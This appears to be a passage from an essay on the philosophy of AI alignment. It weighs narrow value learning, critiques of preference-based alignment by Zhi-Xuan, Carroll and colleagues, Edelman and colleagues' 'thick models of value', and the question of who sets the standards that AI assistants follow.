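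The narrow aim requires the assistant to infer less. It doesn't need to know her views on questions she has never considered, such as how many people there should be in the distant future. It also doesn't need a complete explanation of her behaviour, because different explanations often imply the same next step. The woman who walks to work by way of a café may love the walk or the café, but either way she will want to know that the street ahead is closed. Where her preferences are vague or inconsistent, the assistant only has to do as well as she would and make any improvements she would accept.

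But even a narrow assistant has to decide which of a user's aims to help with. The woman who keeps postponing her report is trying both to put it off this morning and to finish it by the ninth day. Every post on a tempting feed gives the user something she wants at that moment. A sensible test is whether she would recognise the delay or the scrolling as a mistake, and an assistant can ask her. The test relies on her judgment being steadier than her choices, though, which Sugden doubted.

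Christiano raises the separate worry that narrow help may not be enough. A very capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. He replies that many useful aims are narrow enough to learn. People want to stay in control of the AI systems they use, acquire resources, and better understand what they want. A machine could use all its ability to pursue these aims and leave the harder questions to its users, while pointing out mistakes in their reasoning.

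This is a good reason not to begin with the ambitious aim, but Christiano accepts that the machine would need a robust understanding of "control". If it learned the concept from cases in which people understood what they were approving, it might not detect when they started to approve plans they couldn't follow. The narrow aim also doesn't rule out helping a swindler arrange his appointments, since that is what he is trying to do, so some other standard has to exclude it.

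### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such standards should be the target in the first place. They call the usual approach preferentist and reject four claims that support it.

The claim about psychology is that people act, with some random error, to maximise a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's errors are systematic, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty and loyalty. People may have no rate at which they would trade one value for another, in which case no single number for each outcome can represent what they care about. The preference reversals and the person with no view about the pyramids and the panda both support this. But a defender of preferences could switch to incomplete rankings or several scales, and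 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend work on both. This part of their argument therefore improves the description of preferences without replacing them.

Some argue that any rational agent maximises expected utility, so advanced AI systems will have to do so as well. One reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can still avoid exploitation. Suppose it has no view on how A compares with B, but prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−. If it swaps A for B and then B for A−, it ends up with something worse than it started with. It can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. A useful machine therefore needn't have a utility function, though it doesn't follow that training will produce machines without one. Expected utility theory also can't be used to decide which preferences a machine should have, because it permits any consistent preferences,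 however cruel.

They then consider what it means to serve one person. They accept that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. But a general assistant has to deal with preferences that change over time and vary with the situation, so "satisfy her preferences" has no definite meaning. The woman who might learn to love either opera or quarrels has at least three sets of preferences that the app could satisfy. They propose that the assistant instead do what a good assistant would do.

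The last claim is that serving many people means satisfying their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that combining preferences is impossible to compute in practice, rewards people for misreporting what they want, and confuses what people like with what they think is acceptable. They propose that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards, and that different systems should have different standards.

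The college-advice chatbot learned to leave out grants for poorer students. A standard for college advisers could require it to mention financial help to any student who might need it, however few such students there are. Developers then wouldn't have to work out how strongly each student felt about it.

The chatbot can't use the same standard to work out whether this student would be happier in a city or a small town. A good adviser has to find that out, and can get it wrong. Standards settle some questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether to hand a smoker another cigarette before anyone knows if he really wants to quit. The assistant still has to infer the rest, which requires a model of how the person chooses.

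### Richer models of value

Edelman and colleagues agree that preferences leave out too much, and want to change how machines represent what people care about. When someone puts her career before her friends, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. A ranking of her preferences can also show that she puts honesty above convenience, but not that she does so because honesty makes trust possible. Without that reason, a machine has little basis for handling a new case.

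They are equally critical of writing values down in plain language and leaving a model to interpret them, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. Text can contain slogans as easily as values, and vague principles fail in new situations. One of their examples is an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

They call their alternative "thick models of value". Such a model would restrict what can count as a value, as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without dictating which values anyone should hold. It would distinguish values from cravings and passing fashions, represent shared norms, and record how values support one another. For example, if a user asked for help with her health, the assistant might find out that she wanted energy and enjoyment rather than the longest possible life.

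They want institutions to use these models too, because even a faithful assistant may work for a company that measures the wrong thing. For example, a user wants real connection, but the platform tracks its number of daily users instead, and its investors track quarterly revenue.

A structured account of someone's reasons could help with cases like the polite guest and the last apple, but the machine would still have to infer those reasons from what the person says and does. People can be wrong about their own reasons, and several accounts may fit the same words. The rule for separating a value from a craving is also a normative assumption. Edelman and colleagues more or less accept this, but argue that every method makes such assumptions and that it is better to state them. They describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

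### Who sets the standards?

A preferentist can reply that agreed standards are themselves preferences. When people negotiate a rule for college advisers, each compares possible rules and favours some over others, and a preference is a comparative evaluation of this kind. On Hausman's account, a person's total ranking already includes her views about what is fair.

In that broad sense the preferentist is right, but the question people are asked still matters. A well-off student asked "Which of these answers do you like more?" may vote against reading about grants. If she is asked "What should an adviser tell every student?", she may consider students who aren't like her and support a rule that wastes a little of her own time. Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment allows for this. However, the order and wording of the questions can still affect the answers, and people who know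 what is at stake can exaggerate.

Negotiation also favours whoever loses least by walking away. A company that will release its chatbot with or without an agreement can hold out for weak rules, while people who badly need the service may accept almost anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the relevant stakeholders to agree, but somebody first has to decide who is relevant, and whether that includes people who never use the system but live with its effects. A standard can also be bad even if everyone present agrees to it. Edelman and colleagues use the rejection of slavery as an example of real moral progress, which we can't tell from a change of taste using only a record of changing preferences. A record of changing agreements would have the same problem unless it also included the reasons people gave and some way of judging them.
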